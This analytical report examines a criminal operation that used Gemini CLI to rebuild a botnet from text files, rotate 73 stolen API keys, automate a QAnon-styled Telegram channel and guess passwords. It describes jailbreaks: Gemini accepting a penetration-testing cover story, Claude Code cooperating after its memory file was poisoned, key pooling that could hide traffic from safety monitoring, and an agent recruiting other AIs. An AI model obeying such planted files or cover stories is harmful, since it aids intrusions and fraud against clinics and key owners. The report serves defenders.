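The three files lacked some of what the operation needed, although Trend Micro writes that they contain all of it, server code included. On 23 March the agent installed the server from a package that also held server code and malware. Someone with only the text files would need an agent to write those programs again. This would probably work because the programs were simple, but TrendAI has not published a test. The operator also needed logins for the rented server and for Cloudflare. On the evening of the move, the operator had Gemini save access tokens and cloud accounts in a separate file, according to Trend Micro's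 May report.

### The argument about takedowns

A takedown means shutting down or seizing the servers a criminal operation depends on. TrendAI argues that takedowns still work but do much less damage when the operator has an agent with the right files. If a hosting company or the police remove a server, the operator can rent another and have the agent rebuild everything in a few minutes. Someone else with the files could also take over from the operator, and sharing them takes only a forum post or a private message. Malware scanners are unlikely to flag the files because they contain ordinary text. TrendAI concludes that the method will probably spread.

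The researchers contrast this with malware-as-a-service, in which a developer rents out malicious software, often with servers and customer support. Customers need little skill, but they all depend on one supplier. Investigators who get into the supplier's systems can cut off many customers at once and may identify them.

Such businesses keep user records that can leak, whereas sending a text file from one person to another creates no customer list. Intruders broke into WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, and exposed the emails, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). A leak from the criminal forum DarkForums revealed the internet addresses of 44,300 users, according to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026).

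But central suppliers also recover from disruption. DarkForums replaced BreachForums, which law enforcement had reportedly seized, and took over many of its users. Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026) describes many forums returning after takedowns with a new address and better security. EvilTokens, a phishing service with built-in AI, stayed online after the security company Sekoia exposed it and later added more AI features, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

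In June, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, said that sellers of criminal AI tools use websites, Telegram channels and forum threads in parallel, so the others serve as backups if one is taken down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Some sellers also offer tools that customers run on their own machines, such as APEX AI, which plans attacks. @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？* points out that seizing the seller's logs may not be enough to trace the users of such a tool.

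Text files would therefore make an existing problem worse. TrendAI also overstates the change when it writes that, before AI, an operation like this required hiring someone with years of specialised experience. People without that experience could already buy malware-as-a-service instead.

### What a rebuild would need

The public evidence that an agent can rebuild a botnet from such files comes from one server move by the botnet's own operator, who chose the time, had the necessary logins and could still reach the old server. Even so, getting the bots back took 2 hours 40 minutes and a manual shutdown, which is still fast compared with the time it usually takes to get a court order for a server. After a real takedown, the operator would have lost the old server without warning, and possibly the accounts and web address too.

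A stranger with the files would have started with no bots. The skill file covered infecting another computer, but someone would still have to get the malware to run on it. The clinic's machines were already infected when the agent moved the server, so the rebuild did not test that step.

The web address may be harder to replace than the server. Malware needs an address to check in to, and its author normally writes one or more into the code. On 23 March Cloudflare was dividing traffic between the old server and the new one, which suggests that both used the same address and that the operator changed only the machine behind it. If so, seizing the old server would have achieved little, because the operator could have connected another in its place. Taking away the address would have disrupted the botnet more, because unless the malware had a second address to try, the bots could not have found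 any new server Gemini set up. TrendAI does not mention a backup address.

The files also need a model that will follow them, as TrendAI itself acknowledges, but this may not be much of an obstacle. Check Point Research describes an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude refused at first but cooperated after the attacker put penetration-testing material into its memory file. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

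An attacker can also run a downloadable model on a rented server, where no AI company sees the requests or can close the account. Help Net Security reported that mentions of such models rose sharply between February and August 2026 on 16 criminal forums that the security company Bitsight studied. The bandcampro operator used Gemini instead, so every request went through Google, although TrendAI writes that the method leaves no centralised service to trace.

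### Whether the files have spread

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has sold these three files or used them to run another botnet. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, since people can share text privately and an agent can reword it in seconds.

The closest case is BOSSAI, which the security company Acronis described on 4 November. One operator used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. The operator used reusable instructions to carry procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). This suggests that written instructions can outlast a single operation, but because the same person reused them, it doesn't show how well they would work for a stranger.

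An attacking agent called Skynet tried to recruit other AI systems into a botnet. It sent its full instructions to a decoy AI system that Symantec, another security company, had set up, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The agents in the six-hour theft of logins that Google investigated also followed text playbooks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

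The Skynet case also shows that when an operator keeps an operation in plain language, anyone who gets the files can read the plan. The bandcampro operator had the same problem after leaving the working files exposed.

Attackers have been sharing complete programs. Help Net Security reported that the FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing tool run by AI agents, since at least August, with healthcare among the targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from basic prompting to systems of several agents. An attacker who can download a finished program has less need for someone else's botnet notes.

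Many criminals also seem to need more than instructions. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum users sharing prompt templates and workflows, but also a rise since January in offers to hire or work with specialists who can put AI to use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that a method for using AI, combined with knowledge of the field, set the more successful users apart. If a short file could replace that knowledge, criminals would have less reason to pay a specialist.

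The security company ESET examined 900,000 public skill files, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. Some of these were tools for attackers, and others were traps for ordinary users who might install them. The article doesn't count the two kinds separately, so the increase doesn't measure the trade in criminal playbooks.

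### Inspecting the files that agents trust

VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus products, provides good evidence for TrendAI's point about malware scanners. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) write in *Beyond source code* that scanners that look for known patterns frequently fail to detect malicious instruction files. One skill file that told agents to steal API keys and other secrets went undetected for nearly two months. Another openly covered stealing Windows logins, yet only a few products flagged it.

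VirusTotal's solution, introduced in February, is to have Gemini 3 Flash analyse whole skill packages, including any scripts they refer to (VirusTotal, 2026). The model summarises what a package would do, such as downloading and running outside code or opening sensitive data, regardless of its description. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore looking for the sort of instructions that another Gemini model followed for the bandcampro operator. This is reasonable because the model only has to describe the instructions, not follow them. But the skill for stealing Windows logins carried a notice restricting it to authorised use, and whether a user is authorised is as hard to check as the operator's cover story.

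Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra advise organisations to define which instruction files a software project may contain, to have new ones reviewed automatically and to give coding agents as little access as possible. This advice is useful for companies whose programmers download other people's skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* that public collections do little vetting and that skills run with the user's privileges. Removing a bad skill from a collection doesn't delete copies users have already downloaded. TechRadar reported in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* that after Vercel and Microsoft took down a group of malicious skills, users still had to remove them from their own systems.

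None of this would have protected the dental clinic. The operator's agent needed the files, but the infected computers did not, and nothing in TrendAI's account suggests the files were ever on them. Google was better placed to inspect the memory file because Gemini CLI sent its text with every prompt. In May, Trend Micro called on AI companies to make memory files resistant to jailbreaks.

### Detection and takedown practice

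Defenders often share lists of file names, web addresses and other traces of known malware. An agent can change all of these on request, so Trend Micro advises defenders to look for behaviour that is harder to change. It recommends watching for regular check-ins, PowerShell scripts that run from unusual places, and new Windows triggers that start programs automatically. Legitimate software does some of these things too, but finding all of them on a receptionist's computer would be a good reason to investigate.

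An attacker can also change how the bots behave. The operator could have asked Gemini to make them check in at random intervals, or once an hour, though longer gaps would have meant waiting longer for answers. Attackers who use agent-based tools currently favour speed over stealth, which makes them easier to catch, but Google expects that to change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

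Check Point Research is less optimistic about detection. Every AI-run operation in its spring report came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not the victims' own defences. TrendAI's discovery of the bandcampro files fits that pattern. But ordinary security products at the clinic forced the operator to change the system. If someone had asked why the clinic's computers were attempting the blocked connections, the botnet might have ended then.

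TrendAI recommends that a takedown combine server removal, network blocking and continued monitoring for bots that try to reconnect. The March move suggests that the blocking should cover the web address as well as the machine behind it. If investigators gain control of the address, they can point it to their own server, see which computers check in, and warn the victims.

Cleaning the infected computers does more lasting damage to a botnet than removing its server. If the eight machines at the clinic had been cleaned, the operator would have had to break in again, however quickly Gemini could build a new server. Cleaning is harder when a botnet has many thousands of computers in different countries, whose owners may be impossible to reach.

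### What a small clinic could do

A dental practice can pay an outside company to watch its network, but it is important to agree on who follows up on a warning. A blocked connection may mean that the computer is infected and that the malware will try another route, even though the problem can look solved.

A clinic also has an advantage over a large company because its computers run a few familiar programs and contact few outside services. An IT provider can list those services and investigate anything else that a front-desk machine contacts repeatedly. It could also block every connection not on the list, but someone would then have to update the list whenever the clinic changed its software.

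A clinic can also start by asking its IT provider which remote-access programs it needs and having the rest removed. Antivirus software may not remove them, since they are legitimate products. Acronis looked at more than 1.8 million computers that already ran its remote-management software and found at least one other tool of this kind on 63.1% of them, according to Help Net Security. Some had a legitimate use, while others may have remained after a change of IT provider.

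Few receptionists or dentists need PowerShell, so the provider can restrict it on their computers. Staff can also work from accounts without administrator rights. This malware could restart without those rights, so that step alone would not have kept it out, but the malware would have had less control over the computer. Trend Micro also recommends unique passwords, checks for staff logins in known data breaches, and a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key.

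If a clinic finds an infected machine, it should disconnect the machine and have a specialist preserve the evidence before wiping it. The other computers need checking too, and staff should change their passwords from a clean one. Keeping firewall logs for several months also helps, because the control server in this case wrote nothing to disk, and the clinic's own logs may be the best remaining evidence of how much data left its network.

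## Stolen API keys and Google's response

The operator seems to have charged some of the cost of using Gemini to other people. In its May report, Trend Micro counted 73 probably stolen Gemini API keys that the operator had used.

### How a key works and who pays

A program sends its API key with each request to an online service, which uses the key to determine which customer to charge. According to Google's guide to Gemini keys, a standard key links each request to a project, Google's unit for billing, but does not identify who sent the request. Anyone who copies the key can therefore use it, unless the owner has limited it to particular internet addresses or apps.

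Websites can require people to confirm a login on their phone, but programs use API keys unattended, so nobody is there to confirm. The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. The thief can also use up the owner's quota, which stops the owner's product from working, and may be able to open the owner's files stored with the service.

Stolen keys can lead to large bills. In June 2025 a student exposed a Google Cloud key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and other people used it to run up $55,444 in charges, according to a news story that Naftiko (2026) reposted. Google later waived the bill. Another developer wrote on Reddit that a stolen Gemini key had led to $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* cites that post, an email from a Canadian small business owner with a $10,000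 bill, and a developer's claim of a million-dollar bill. These are the victims' own accounts, and nothing in them links the charges to the bandcampro operator.

### The operator's 73 keys

The operator turned to the keys on 23 March, 42 minutes after the botnet was working again. In a session of about two hours, they pasted 40 keys into Gemini CLI to find out which worked. The agent tested each key and wrote a tool that used them in turn, waiting before reusing any of them. The tool was then published on GitHub as a tidy open-source project in English. TrendAI does not say how many of the 40 keys worked. They are presumably among the 73.

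The operator's cover story doesn't explain this job. A penetration tester who finds a client's key would report it, and would have no reason to spread work over 40 keys. But a company with several keys of its own might want such a tool, so a programmer who found the project on GitHub would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

TrendAI says the operator kept the cost of the operation "near zero" by using and rotating stolen keys. This is plausible for the cost of the AI, usually the expensive part of such work, but the operator also bought stolen login data. The researchers also describe the stolen keys as the operator's only real cost, so the operator may have paid for them.

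The operator may not have needed stolen keys to use Gemini CLI, which had a free daily allowance at the time. The keys were probably more useful for scripts that called Gemini in the background, such as the one that wrote posts for the Telegram channel. The July report doesn't mention the keys, and the other report doesn't say which sessions used them. The Gemini usage for the server move may therefore have been charged to a stolen key's owner or covered by the free allowance.

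TrendAI also does not explain why it thinks the keys were stolen. Some could have come from accounts that the operator or a seller had opened in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group described this practice in May, including a script that registers for premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Theft is still more likely, because the operator was already buying other people's passwords.

TrendAI mentions only the savings, but spreading the work over many keys may also have made the abuse harder to notice. If someone spends $730 on one stolen key, the owner may well ask questions, but the same amount spread evenly over 73 keys adds only $10 to each bill. Google would see small amounts of traffic from many apparently unrelated customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that tools that combine many keys behind one connection could similarly hide individual traffic patterns from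 safety monitoring.

However, the operator may have rotated the keys to get around usage limits rather than to hide. AI companies limit how many requests each customer can send in a given time, and resting keys between uses is an obvious way around those limits. Rotation also would not have hidden everything. The requests may have come from the same few internet addresses, and any Gemini CLI session would have included the text of the memory file, whichever key it used. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that AI companies analyse network data to find this kind of pooled access.

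### Where stolen keys come from

TrendAI has not published the source of the 73 keys. They may have come from the stolen login data the operator bought. That data came from infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy passwords and other secrets from infected computers. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), some infostealers now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Programmers are good targets because their computers often hold keys that their employers pay for.

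Other criminals collect keys from companies' servers. Help Net Security reported in September that Google had found a server that attackers used to sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Attackers can also steal keys by tampering with software that many companies install. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a program that connects companies to several AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many AI keys.

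Attackers can find many keys without breaking into anything. The security company Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys that also gave access to Gemini, as Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* in February 2026. Their owners included large financial institutions, recruitment firms, security companies and Google itself. Most had presumably published the keys for another purpose, such as showing a map.

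Mobile apps contain many more Google keys, but it is unclear how many work with Gemini. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports that 39.5% of 250,000 scanned Android apps, or almost 99,000, had a Google key in their code. These apps contained more than 35,000 different keys. Quokka, which sells software for testing mobile apps, did not publish how many of the keys worked with Gemini, so the "hundreds of thousands" in its title is a guess at how many apps might be affected.

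A smaller study suggests that the real number is much lower. The security company CloudSEK scanned the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and verified the keys it found. CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* reports 32 keys in 22 apps, or 0.22% of those scanned. The rate could be higher among all apps, because developers of popular apps may be more careful than others and Google had already begun blocking exposed keys by then. But the gap between 0.22% and Quokka's 39.5% is so large that Quokka's count is a poor measure of access to Gemini.

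### How a map key became a Gemini key

A shop that wants a Google map on its website puts a key in the page to identify itself to Google. Visitors' browsers need the key to load the map, so anyone can read it in the page's code. For more than a decade, Google told developers that such keys were not secrets. This advice was reasonable at the time because the keys were meant to identify customers for billing, not to protect private data.

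Google then let Gemini accept the same type of key. When someone switched on Gemini for a project, every unrestricted key in that project could use it, including keys that had been on public web pages for years. A programmer might have switched it on to try out an idea, without knowing that a colleague had once used the same project for a map. The map key would then also work for Gemini, although the owner had never chosen to allow this, and Leon writes that Google sent no warning.

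Google Cloud's default setting made this worse. New keys were unrestricted unless the customer chose otherwise, so a key created for a map could also work with Gemini.

Google had the same problem. Truffle Security found a key on a Google product's public website that had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The key worked when the researchers tried it on Gemini.

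Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, four months before the operator pasted in the 40 keys. Google first replied that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers provided examples from Google's own websites. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. It also started looking for other leaked keys, but was still working on the underlying fault when Leon published the findings in February. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* (2026) also credits the research with prompting Google to block leaked keys.

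There is no evidence that any of the operator's keys were old map keys. They could equally have been ordinary Gemini keys stolen from a programmer's computer, and the difference matters for judging what Google did next.

### What Google's new rules would have stopped

On 7 May 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had gone unused for a long time. From 19 June, Gemini rejected all unrestricted keys, which Google confirmed on its developer forum, citing unauthorised use and billing risks. Google also planned to reject all standard keys in September and replace them with "auth keys", which are tied to a specific account in the customer's project and work only with Gemini by default. In early September, Google's guide still described the rejection of standard keys as a future change, so it is unclear whether Google kept to the date.

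| Type of stolen key | From 19 June 2026 | Once Google ends standard keys |
|---|---|---|
| Standard key with no restrictions, such as an old map key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Standard key restricted to Gemini | Works | Rejected |
| Auth key | Works until Google or the owner disables it | Works until Google or the owner disables it |

The June rule largely closed the route that Truffle Security had found. Someone who copied an unrestricted map key from a web page could no longer use it to run Gemini at the owner's expense. The rule did much less to protect ordinary Gemini keys, because keys made in Google AI Studio, Google's website for developers, were already restricted to Gemini. That restriction doesn't limit who can use a key, so a thief could still run Gemini with a stolen one.

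Google told owners to restrict their keys to Gemini if they wanted to keep using them, but restricting a key that had already leaked would have kept it working for the thief too. Google's guide does tell owners to replace a leaked key and disable the old one, but an owner has to know about the leak first. Some developers also had trouble finding the keys Google meant. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a developer on Google's forum described checking all of an organisation's projects without working out which key it was.

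Auth keys should help more with theft, since Google says it can quickly block any that its systems identify as leaked. This will probably work best for keys that appear in public, for example on GitHub. A key that an infostealer copies from a private computer may never appear anywhere Google can search, so Google would have to recognise the theft from how the key is used.

These changes came too late to affect the sessions in the logs. The last session was on 21 April, more than two weeks before Google blocked dormant keys and 59 days before it rejected unrestricted ones. If the June rule had been in force in March, it would have blocked whichever of the 40 keys were unrestricted, but TrendAI has not published how many were. The operator's tool was designed to work with many keys, so losing some might only have slowed it down.

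Key owners can do more than Google's rules require. A company whose software runs on its own servers can limit a key to those servers' internet addresses, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. Google also recommends alerts for sudden rises in cost, which would help against someone spending $1,700 an hour but probably not against someone who adds a few dollars to each of 73 bills.

### Closing accounts

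Google did not reply to The Register when Lyons covered the case in May. Neither TrendAI report quotes the company, and it is unclear whether Google has commented on this operator since. The reports do not say whether TrendAI gave Google the list of keys, whether Google closed any accounts the operator held, or whether anyone warned the keys' owners.

On 11 May, around the time TrendAI found the operator's files, Google listed three general ways it limits the abuse of Gemini. It uses classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful requests or answers, builds protections into the model, and disables malicious accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group said Google applies lessons from real attacks to both the classifiers and the models. The group's report does not give the number of accounts Google disabled.

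Disabling an account works well when it belongs to the attacker, but a stolen key belongs to a customer, and closing that customer's account would punish the victim. Google can block the key instead, but an attacker with dozens of keys can switch to the next one. The operators of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini, could for example replace its Gemini keys remotely without reinstalling it. Google Threat Intelligence Group took this as a sign that the developers expected defenders to block the keys.

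Blocking API keys can make abuse more expensive and less convenient, but it can't replace better safeguards in the model. If Gemini had refused more of the operator's requests, it would have done so no matter whose key the operator used or who was paying.

In its report of 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing trade in AI access. According to Help Net Security, the group called the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. Criminals sought accounts for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, and Mitchell reports that average prices had more than doubled since the start of the year. The number of sellers had also risen sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. If prices doubled while the number of sellers grew, demand probably grew faster than supply.

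ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that in February, Google found criminals selling hacking AIs that they claimed were custom-made but that ran on public models, including Gemini. Some buyers may not know this. Stolen API keys helped keep these services running, and a seller who uses them can charge customers while the keys' owners pay for the model.

Google again reported in September that it had disabled accounts and other assets, and had used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. The same report described an intruder who got into a company's Google Cloud account using a GitHub access token that a programmer had accidentally exposed. According to ITmedia, the intruder switched on Google's business version of Gemini, started powerful computers and requested more graphics processors, all at the company's expense. The intruder also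 created a new account with its own key to keep access. Google's June rule would not have prevented this, because someone who controls a customer's cloud account can create valid keys.

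## Passwords, fraud and what the campaign gained

The operator's oldest known project was a Telegram channel for American conservatives. Its profile described the owner as a US Air Force veteran of the Cold War, according to TechRadar. The operator opened the channel on 6 February 2021, a month after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook and Twitter were then removing many followers of QAnon, and many of those people were moving to Telegram. QAnon was a conspiracy theory that promised a secret war against the "deep state" and mass arrests of Trump's enemies. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers when TrendAI examined it.

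Trend Micro's May report divides the channel's history into three periods. In 2021 and 2022 the operator mostly forwarded posts from two other channels, which promoted dubious tokens on Stellar, a legitimate cryptocurrency network. One token was supposedly a gold-backed Russian rouble. Trend Micro doesn't name the two channels, but one may have been Whiplash347, which Hive Pro's *Gemini on Payroll* (2026) lists among the campaign's Telegram handles. While investigating a QAnon trading scheme that lost investors millions, Logically Facts found that a channel of that name mostly forwarded messages from cryptocurrency groups.

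From January 2023, the operator posted links to ordinary news stories and added a few QAnon catchphrases. He began using AI in the third period, which started in September 2025.

### Automating the channel

The operator first used AI for pictures and later for whole posts. The system that wrote the posts, "Quantum Patriot", dates from the evening of 23 March 2026, a few hours after the botnet moved servers. It sent news stories to Gemini, which rewrote them in the voice of an American veteran and looked for a hidden meaning in each. Gemini turned an NBC report about talks between Trump and Iran into a post about a failing "Cabal". The operator could approve each post before it appeared or let the system publish without review.

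On the first night, the operator was away for about nine and a half hours, probably asleep, and returned to find that the system had posted every 20 minutes, which would make about 28 posts. Russian slang had also slipped into the English text, including a word for "bro". Gemini then rewrote the schedule so that the channel was silent from 3 to 6 a.m. US Eastern time, posted a greeting at 7 and was busiest around midday.

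The operator probably gathered most of the channel's 17,000 subscribers by hand, although Trend Micro presents them as a result of the jailbroken Gemini. TrendAI has not published subscriber numbers over time, but the channel was more than four and a half years old when the operator began using AI, and over five when Gemini began writing posts automatically. Automation would have made the channel less work to run.

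### Why TrendAI considers it fraud

Because the operator was a Russian speaker posing as an American patriot, TrendAI looked for signs of a state influence campaign. It searched the channel for words such as "Putin", "Kremlin" and "Ukraine" and found at least one in 1,317 messages, or 6.4% of the total. None of those messages advocated Russian interests, and the operator never told Gemini to write anything that did.

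That search is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a government that wanted to deepen American divisions could do so without mentioning Russia, and posts about a secret cabal would suit that purpose well. Nothing public points to a government, and the operator's own words are better evidence than the search. According to Security Boulevard, the operator called the subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to deceive. The operator's question about pump-and-dump earnings concerned the same people, since the operator assumed a chatbot on the channel would have 5,000 active users.

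The audience also suited a fraudster. QAnon drew on an older belief called NESARA, whose followers expect the announcement of a secret economic revolution. New Lines Magazine found that scammers target people who hold these beliefs and use cryptocurrency to take their savings. Someone who already expects a new financial system may be more willing to trust an unfamiliar token or wallet.

### The wallet, the chatbot and the token

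On 9 September 2025 the operator offered subscribers a cryptocurrency wallet called StellarMonster, with a welcome bonus of up to 1,000 lumens, Stellar's currency (about $380). The post came through a second channel that impersonated Trump, according to Hive Pro. The wallet was really GoToResolve, a legitimate tool that IT staff use to control computers remotely. Anyone who installed it gave the operator lasting access to their files and clipboard.

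The fake wallet also invited users to import an existing wallet by typing in its seed phrase, a list of words (often 12) that can restore the wallet. Anyone who has the phrase can move the money, and there is usually no bank to reverse the payment.

TrendAI found at least one victim whose wallets the operator emptied. The operator had cracked a password, obtained the victim's 12-word phrase and collected more than 40 of their wallet addresses. TrendAI doesn't say that the victim had installed StellarMonster, the fake wallet. The cracked password suggests that the operator got the phrase another way, since he wouldn't have needed a password if the victim had typed the phrase into StellarMonster. Most blockchains are public, so TrendAI could probably work out the loss from the addresses, but it hasn't published a figure.

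The chatbot followed on 4 April 2026. It ran on Venice.ai, an AI platform that emphasises privacy, and posed as a terminal of the "Quantum Financial System", which believers expect to replace the banks. Free users could ask three questions a day and earned more by recruiting others, with no limit after 50 referrals. The chatbot was not working when TrendAI examined it. TrendAI doesn't say how many people had used it, so it is unclear whether the operator came close to the 5,000 users in the pump-and-dump plan.

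The operator also announced the sale of a Stellar-based token called HYPE. Trend Micro writes that blockchain records confirmed the sale was "disrupted before it produced any meaningful returns". Hive Pro says the token had no recorded transactions. Neither explains who or what disrupted the sale, and the lack of transactions could also mean that nobody wanted to buy the token.

### How a model guesses passwords

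The operator's password work relied on people reusing passwords or changing them slightly, which they do because they have too many accounts to remember a separate password for each. Wang, Jan and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service*, studied 61.5 million leaked passwords belonging to 28.8 million users. They found that 38% of the users had reused the same password on different sites and 20% had modified an old one to make a new one.

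An attacker who has a person's leaked password can try it on that person's other accounts. If it fails, the attacker can try likely changes, such as a different year at the end or a capital letter at the start. Most people make the same few kinds of change, so a short list of guesses can be enough. A language model can produce such a list because its training data contain many names, dates and writing habits. Several old passwords from the same person are more useful than one because they show what that person tends to keep and change.

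According to Trend Micro's July report, the operator looked up email addresses in AntiPublic, a database of leaked logins, and gave the model the passwords it returned. A separate program then tried the model's guesses on the administrator pages of sites built with WordPress, a popular website-building program. The May report describes a script that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 20 likely passwords per account. TrendAI adds that the operator could have improved the guesses with details from LinkedIn, but does not say the operator did.

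By May the operator had broken into 29 WordPress administrator accounts at weapons retailers, law offices, medical practices and small commercial sites. An administrator can usually change every page of a site and install software on it, so a break-in at an online shop may also put its customers at risk. TrendAI doesn't say what the operator did with the access.

It is also unclear how many of the 29 passwords Gemini guessed. In July TrendAI wrote only that the guesses had "a few successes". The 29 may include passwords from break-ins before the logs began, or leaked passwords that account owners had reused unchanged.

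### Whether Gemini guessed well

TrendAI writes that the AI's guesses were more efficient than random ones. That is almost certainly true, but random guessing is a very weak baseline, because attackers use programs such as Hashcat, which apply common changes to lists of known passwords. TrendAI has not published a comparison with such a program. It also hasn't published the number of accounts the operator tried, so readers can't tell whether 29 successes is a high or low rate.

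In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models to guess the passwords of 20,000 invented people from details such as their names, birth dates and hobbies. The best model guessed 1.34% of the passwords within ten tries, whereas the main conventional methods guessed 17% to 31%. These results probably understate what Gemini could do, because the models were tiny by current standards and had no old passwords to work from.

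Models guess passwords much better after training on leaked ones. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, by Zou, An and Wang, describes general models such as ChatGPT-4o as limited, but the paper's specially trained models used personal details to guess between 12.5% and 31.6% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 attempts. *PassGPT+* (2026) found that what a model has learned from ordinary text helps once it has also trained on leaked passwords. But in *MAYA* (2025), a comparison of password-guessing methods, Hashcat beat all but one of the trained models on some sets of passwords, though it fell behind on larger sets. Nothing public suggests that the operator trained a model, so the results for untrained models are probably a better guide to this case.

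Attackers could also exploit modified passwords long before they had Gemini. A program Wang and colleagues built in 2017 guessed 30% of them within ten attempts. A newer program, described in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026), guessed 25.4% of ordinary users' modified passwords within 100 attempts, and 10.3% for more security-conscious users. The studies used different data, so the lower figures don't mean that the newer program is worse. Gemini's main benefit to the operator was therefore probably convenience, because someone with little skill could get plausible guesses without finding, training or understanding a specialised program.

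The result was also small compared with the later theft reported in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

### The failed break-in

In another session, the operator gave Gemini CLI a stolen export from 1Password, a program that stores a person's passwords. The agent worked out which company the victim had access to and found an internal administration page. Trend Micro says the agent also found a way to use the company's VPN, which lets staff connect from outside, and Duo, which asks them to confirm a login on a second device. Trend Micro doesn't explain how the agent would have got past that confirmation.

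The attempt failed because the conversation grew too long. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and in a long session it may lose access to earlier results. TrendAI considers this the only reason for the failure. If so, the targeted company was lucky, because the operator could have started a new session with a short summary, much as they had done for the botnet.

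This failure is hard to reconcile with the May report, which says the operator "infiltrated at least one company" without naming it or describing the break-in. TrendAI may have counted the 1Password case in May because the agent had got partway into the company's systems, then judged it more strictly in July. But it seems more likely that the unnamed company was the dental clinic, though TrendAI hasn't confirmed this. The clinic is the only business whose own computers the operator is known to have controlled, and the May report covers the server move without mentioning the clinic. Counting the clinic and the "company" as two victims could therefore count the same business twice.

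TrendAI mentions a third candidate in one sentence of its July report. It says the operator had the AI hack into a large online shop using stolen cookies, the small files that let a website recognise someone who has already logged in. TrendAI does not name the shop or give a date or result, and the sentence appears in a passage about fraud the operator was planning.

### Fraud that stayed on paper

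The telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada is documented only as a plan, and neither report mentions a call, a recruited caller or a victim. The operator asked Gemini how professional call centres run such frauds, and the model's suggestions included schemes based on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and Health Canada, the Canadian health department. According to the July report, the AI also developed a scam bot that used psychological manipulation, but the report does not state whether the operator used it on anyone.

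Hive Pro also says the operator was behind phishing sites that imitated Germany's DZ Bank, an Irish banking association and a cryptocurrency exchange. These sites do not appear in TrendAI's two reports, and there is no public account of whether they deceived anyone.

### Gains and harm

| Activity | Known result | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency theft | At least one victim's wallets emptied | The amount, and whether there were other victims |
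| Dental clinic | Eight computers under the operator's control | Whether the operator took patient records |
| WordPress sites | 29 administrator accounts broken into | What the operator did with them |
| 1Password export | Attempt failed | The company's name |
| HYPE token | No meaningful income | What disrupted the sale |
| Telephone fraud | Planning only | Whether the operator took it further |

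Nobody has published a total for the money the operator made. Trend Micro describes the financial results it observed as limited, and says the case shows that AI can enlarge an operation without making it a success. That is a fair reading of the evidence since September 2025, but it is little help in judging the channel's first two years, when the operator was promoting other people's tokens and may have earned something from subscribers who bought them.

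The harm could also be much greater than the operator's profit. The clinic and the owners of the 29 websites would have had to pay for repairs even if the operator earned nothing from them.

### Protecting accounts

The unique passwords that Trend Micro recommends have to be unrelated to one another, because the model would try an old password with a new year on the end. In practice, this means letting a password manager generate them. The manager then needs good protection too, as the 1Password case shows.

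Trend Micro also advises checking for leaked logins, but an exact-match check would miss a slightly altered password. *Might I Get Pwned* (2021) proposed a service that also warns users when their password is similar to a leaked one, and tested several ways to measure similarity.

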